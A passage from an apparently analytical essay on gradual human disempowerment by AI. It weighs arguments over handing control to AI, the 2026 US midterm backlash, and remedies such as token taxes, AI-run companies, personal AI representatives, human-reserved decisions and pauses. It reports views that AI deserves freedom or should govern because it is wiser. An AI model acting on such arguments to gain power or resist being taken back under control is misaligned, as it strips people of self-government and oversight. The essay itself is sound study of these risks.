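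These accounts make it plausible that people in the test world could have full lives. But a full life doesn't replace self-government, which many people value even when someone else would govern better. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, when it was still under American rule, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. On his view, people with no part in their government would lose something even if it governed perfectly.

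Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Few people object to children being unable to vote, and nobody thinks the public should vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But a cancer patient can still refuse treatment. Her doctors know better than she does which drug will give her another year, but not whether that year is worth the side effects to her. Similarly, AI's superior knowledge would give people a reason to trust its methods, but it wouldn't entitle AI to choose their goals.

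It is hard to say how much it would matter if people were sidelined but lived well. Few people would accept famine or a devastating war to keep control of distant galaxies. Most have almost no influence over world events even today, and many live happily. But sidelined people would also lose the chance to win influence by acting together, which has mattered most to people whose rulers had overlooked them.

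### Consciousness, consent and a way back

The main arguments depend on facts about the test world that its comforts don't settle.

| Argument | If the AI isn't conscious | If people agreed to the handover | If people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has lost its potential | The loss may be almost total | People chose the loss, but it remains | Most of the potential survives |
| People are dominated | Little changes | They are still unfree | The objection is much weaker |
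| People no longer govern themselves | Little changes | Weaker, but only for those who agreed | The objection mostly disappears |
| AI deserves freedom (Barnett) | It still counts if it has preferences | Helpful, but AI's claim doesn't rest on it | Taking freedom back might wrong the AI |
| Wiser AI should decide (Bentham's Bulldog) | Far fewer minds stand to benefit | Helpful, but not essential | Desirable in the early stages |
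| Aligned AI serves people better (Davidson) | Little changes | Important, since it acts on their wishes | Important if their wishes change |

Whether AI systems are conscious makes the greatest difference to the value of everything beyond Earth. If they feel nothing and only feelings matter, they could fill a billion galaxies with activity that benefits nobody. If they are conscious, people might be a tiny minority of all the minds that matter. Bentham's Bulldog cites Bostrom's guess that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that their interests would easily outweigh our loss of influence. But with that many minds, it would be an enormous disaster if AI systems made a moral mistake or created minds that suffered. Barnett's view depends less on whether AI systems have feelings, since he thinks complex preferences are enough to give an AI moral weight.

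Consent would make the test world easier to defend, but people might lose power gradually without ever consenting to it. The freight company agreed to drop its human checks, and thousands of other companies might do the same, without anybody agreeing to the world that resulted. A referendum would be better, provided voters could check what AI told them about the choice. Even then, they couldn't consent for people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his future freedom. A generation that handed over power forever would give up its descendants' freedom as well as its own.

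A handover that people could reverse would be much less troubling. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process through which people could take back control, similar to a constitutional convention, at least if the handover happens early. MacAskill's proposals include explicitly temporary commitments. But if people could really use such a process, they would still have the power to change civilisation's course, so they would have delegated, as Davidson recommends, and not been sidelined. If the process existed only on paper, like the British monarch's right to refuse a law, they would be back in the test world.

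The chance to learn more is a strong reason to avoid making the handover permanent too soon. Suppose a permanent handover is worth 100 if AI proves worthy of it and 0 if it doesn't, while permanent human control is worth 50. If AI has an 80% chance of being worthy, handing over now has an expected value of 80. But if people could wait until they knew, they would hand over only to worthy AI and otherwise keep control, for an expected value of

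0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 10. Even a century's delay would put only a tiny share of galaxies out of reach. Bentham's Bulldog offers a better reason to hurry, which is that some crises may unfold too fast for people to handle, and human leaders could do permanent damage before AI took over. That is a good argument for letting AI make urgent decisions sooner, but people could do so and still keep the power to dismiss the AI.

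## Would people notice in time, and what could they do?

People would have to notice that they were losing influence while they could still do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be hard because losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, so a remedy for one can make another worse.

Suppose AI takes over most jobs in a country, and voters win a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, funded by a tax on AI companies. People can pay their rent again, but they depend on the state, and the state depends on the companies. When the companies ask for looser rules, the finance minister has a strong reason to agree, because lower AI profits would mean smaller payments. Citizens who want stricter rules have to vote for something that could reduce their own income. If citizens ask the state to stop the companies' AI from spreading propaganda,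 they give the state the power to decide what counts as propaganda.

How far such a spiral goes depends on how strong the links are. Suppose each point of influence lost in one system costs people k points in another, which costs them k times as much again, and so on. For k between 0 and 1, an initial loss of 10 points grows to

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k).

The total is 20 points if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured k. It could be negative if people who lose their jobs organise and win back some of what they lost.

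In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and politics wouldn't keep one another serving people, as they mostly do now. He suggests that people with money could pay for the culture and politics they wanted, which would protect their money. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks the economy and culture could just as easily go wrong together. He worries less about people not getting a basic income than about the spread of the idea that AI should get as much power as possible, as fast as possible. Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could spread this idea even while people were still rich.

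### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that these scenarios leave out conflict. He says they include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them, as if people would not resist. He expects AI to create a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on it, and an opposing bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for limits on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation did.

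People could also react before AI is capable of replacing them. A prediction about AI could prevent what it describes by frightening people into stopping it. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and the withdrawals make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a change in society, caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, that is large enough to redirect AI's development.

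His historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and industry continued to mechanise. These revolts make a quiet transition look unlikely, but they are no reason to expect the protesters to win. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, a government might have police drones and no longer need the protesters' labour.

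### Could people wait until the problem is clearer?

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A slow loss of influence would give people time to study it, and they could use much better AI to help them respond, whereas it may be too late to resist an AI takeover or a coup by the time it is obvious. People would also have stronger reasons to act as they lost more influence.

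But people's power to act might shrink as the evidence improved. In the earlier example of an economy growing at 20% a year, people who waited ten years for proof would have lost most of the leverage a strike gives them today. Governments can reduce this problem by passing laws now that take effect only when some measure, such as labour's share of income, falls below a set level.

Davidson also lists reasons leaders might fail to cooperate even if they saw the danger. There might be hundreds of them, including officials, company owners and senior staff. They would expect to stay alive and comfortable, so they would have little selfish reason to take risks. Some might adopt beliefs that made the loss of influence look harmless, and old grudges could prevent deals that would benefit everyone.

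A lack of trust could be another obstacle. Before relying on a rival's AI to keep an agreement, a country might want its own AI to inspect that system's code and training data. The rival could refuse, because the inspecting AI might send secrets back. Each side would need to inspect the other's AI before letting the other side inspect its own. Davidson thinks such failures are possible but doubts they would go as far as his scenario requires, partly because he expects fewer people to hold power.

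Krueger is more pessimistic. He was the co-author who imagined leaders accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. He thinks the race to build AI already sacrifices long-term interests in this way, and he fears that people will knowingly build AI that seeks power and hand control to it. Davidson asks why people couldn't take control back if the AI wasn't seeking power. They might depend on it too heavily, like the freight company that could no longer afford human checks.

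Another participant asked why leaders would listen to truthful AI advisers when they so often choose bad advisers now. Davidson replied that advisers were more likely to give too little warning about a future that fell far short of what was possible than about one in which everyone died. A comfortable but powerless humanity is an outcome they might fail to warn about.

### How people responded in 2026

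People have begun to react while they are still needed. In an exit poll at the US elections in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Democrats, who generally favour stricter AI rules than President Trump does, won both houses of Congress. But Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

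The clearest result was a backlash against data centres. Voters approved restrictions in 46 of the 47 local ballots decided so far, according to The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy*. Some were outright bans, others only changed planning rules, and 21 were in Ohio, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity.

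That could slow AI, but companies can build elsewhere. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, and analysts expect AI spending to stay strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The voters were also worried largely about electricity, water and sprawl, so a company that supplied its own electricity and used little water might overcome much of their opposition without giving people any more influence over AI.

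National laws will take longer. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Congress will consider safety standards, outside audits, developers' liability for harm and taxes on AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need Republican votes for most bills, and many more if Trump vetoes them.

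The industry also paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the argument. Public First, a group partly funded by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million on the other side. Of its 48 candidates, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit. These results are weak evidence of which message voters preferred.

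The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Axios reported in November that OpenAI had said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and that Anthropic had said it may slow down or hold back.

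These efforts are mainly about models that escape control or help people do harm. An auditor could approve a model that then followed its instructions exactly at a company where nobody understood the business anymore. The response in 2026 is good evidence that people will resist what they can see, such as a data centre next door or a hacked website, but weaker evidence that they will notice when a manager's approval becomes a formality.

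### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people have. The share of income that goes to workers is a useful start, but it wouldn't reveal that a well-paid board approved whatever its AI proposed. Inspectors could also record how often people overrule AI, whether their decisions last, and how long an organisation could operate with its AI switched off. A tax office might practise working for a day without AI, as a hospital practises for a power cut.

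Such tests could reveal that people were losing an ability before they had lost it completely. The tests would take staff time, and some decisions would be worse while the AI was off. Organisations could also learn to pass them without keeping any real control. For example, a ministry required to overrule 5% of its AI's advice could do so only on trivial matters, such as the colour of its leaflets. Inspectors could make this harder by selecting important decisions to test, without warning.

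### Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar a customer spent on tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so Argentina could tax use within its borders even if the model ran in Texas. This would replace some of the income tax that governments lost as people stopped working.

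AI companies could underreport their tokens to evade the tax, so Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an approach borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model works. The first two checks aren't reliable yet, and companies that ran open models on their own computers could avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips. The United States might retaliate against countries that taxed its AI companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

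Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computing operations. If a model could write the same answer with half the computation, a tax on operations would raise half as much revenue, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also raise less if competition made tokens cheaper.

The bigger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt from the tax AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment. The freight company could therefore replace its manager without paying any more tax. The proposal could help fund a basic income, but it would do little to keep employers dependent on people. It would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue.

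Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone capital that they would have to keep invested, spending only the returns. They would then need less help from the government each year. An income of $30,000 a year would require $600,000 per person at a 5% return, or $120,000 at the 25% return in the earlier example of fast growth. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital could help pay for this, but a later government could repeal the law or take the money. People's shares might also give them as little power as Anthropic's public investors have.

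Owning compute could give people more leverage, because they could refuse to let others use it. Suppose every citizen owned a small part of a data centre. Renting it to the highest bidder would give them an income but no say in how it was used. But if they could withdraw their compute together, they could hold something like a strike. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do nearly all the essential work, so such a strike could do far more damage than one by human workers.

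The strike could also shut down hospitals, so the owners would need rules about what to keep running. They would need real control over the machines too, because an AI company that operated the data centre might ignore the strike and leave the computers on.

### Limiting what AI can own

A law against AI owning property would stop AI systems from reinvesting their earnings until people's share of wealth is tiny. But a court would then have nothing to take from an AI system that did harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI needs incentives of its own, because the people responsible for it often can't watch everything it does.

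One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI would run but humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Every legal action would require a digital certificate traceable to the human owners. An A-corp that broke the law would risk losing the money and compute its AI managers needed to pursue their goals, so the managers would have a reason to obey.

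Under this arrangement, humans would still legally own the wealth. However, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have goals that generally match those of their top AI managers, so an owner who didn't understand the business might have little control over it. A stricter law could require owners to approve major decisions, but that would help only if they knew enough to refuse, and companies might move to countries without the requirement.

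### Giving everyone an AI representative

An AI representative for each person could help with this lack of knowledge. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines representatives that invest people's money, defend their interests and warn them when shareholders are losing control of a company or voters are losing control of the state. People could then act before they lost their power.

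To make such representatives possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, with safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Many firms could then compete to offer the most loyal representatives. He thinks this could provide some of the benefits of publishing models openly without the same security risks, and that AI companies could still make about as much money.

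One critic replies that the representatives would arrive too late. While AI was still limited, governments and large companies would gain the most because they would have the best experts to use it. By the time people could use AI well without expertise, ordinary people might already have lost their power. The critic also asks who would pay to run billions of representatives, and what a representative could do for a worker with no job, money or political influence. Another commenter answers that the powerful compete with one another, which could make it harder for any one of them to corrupt the system.

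Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks giving each person an AI representative would help but not be enough, because states and companies have their own goals and would have their own AI. A government might use thousands of advanced models to persuade one person's much weaker representative. Even if the models were equally good, each representative might recommend joining a race that everyone would prefer to stop. Representatives would be more useful if they could make binding agreements with one another, and if institutions still had to take account of ordinary people.

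### Reserving decisions for humans

Some laws already reserve positions for people. The US state of Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. Similar rules for judges, ministers and military commanders would stop competition from removing people from these posts, at least within one country. But the people who hold them could still lack the time or knowledge to use their powers.

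A stronger law would also limit how many decisions each person could approve. At the freight manager's original pace of 30 bids a day, 600 bids would require 20 managers. Hiring that many people might be too expensive for haulage but worthwhile for prison sentences or military strikes. The limit would work only if the people approving decisions had independent information and could refuse without losing their jobs. In war, a country might abandon the rule as soon as the extra time put it at a disadvantage.

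AI companies also make promises about human control in the principles they publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally prioritises not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October, lists human agency among its five main values. If training makes models follow these principles, the models could encourage people to think for themselves and could refuse to help anyone escape legitimate oversight.

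This could be bad for business, because users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked weakening their judgment. The companies can also rewrite their principles. Even a model that treated every user with respect could replace all the staff of a ministry. Outside auditors could test how models behave, but lawmakers would have to decide which jobs to keep for people.

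### Pausing more capable systems

A pause would keep AI from taking over decisions that it can't yet make well. It would also allow time to set up the other protections while employers and governments still need people. More than half of the AI researchers in the November survey favoured a slowdown or a halt, but Trump has refused to consider a pause, according to The Standard.

The main drawback of a pause would be losing the benefits that better AI could have brought, including treatments for people who would die waiting. A country that paused alone could also fall behind its rivals. For a joint pause, governments would need to check that nobody was secretly training a more powerful model. Inspecting data centres and tracking chips might be easier than having rival AI systems examine each other, but countries would still have to let inspectors in.

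Even a perfectly enforced pause on training wouldn't stop companies from using the AI they already had. If they kept automating during a five-year pause, people could have less bargaining power at the end than at the start, and fewer of them might know how to do the work.
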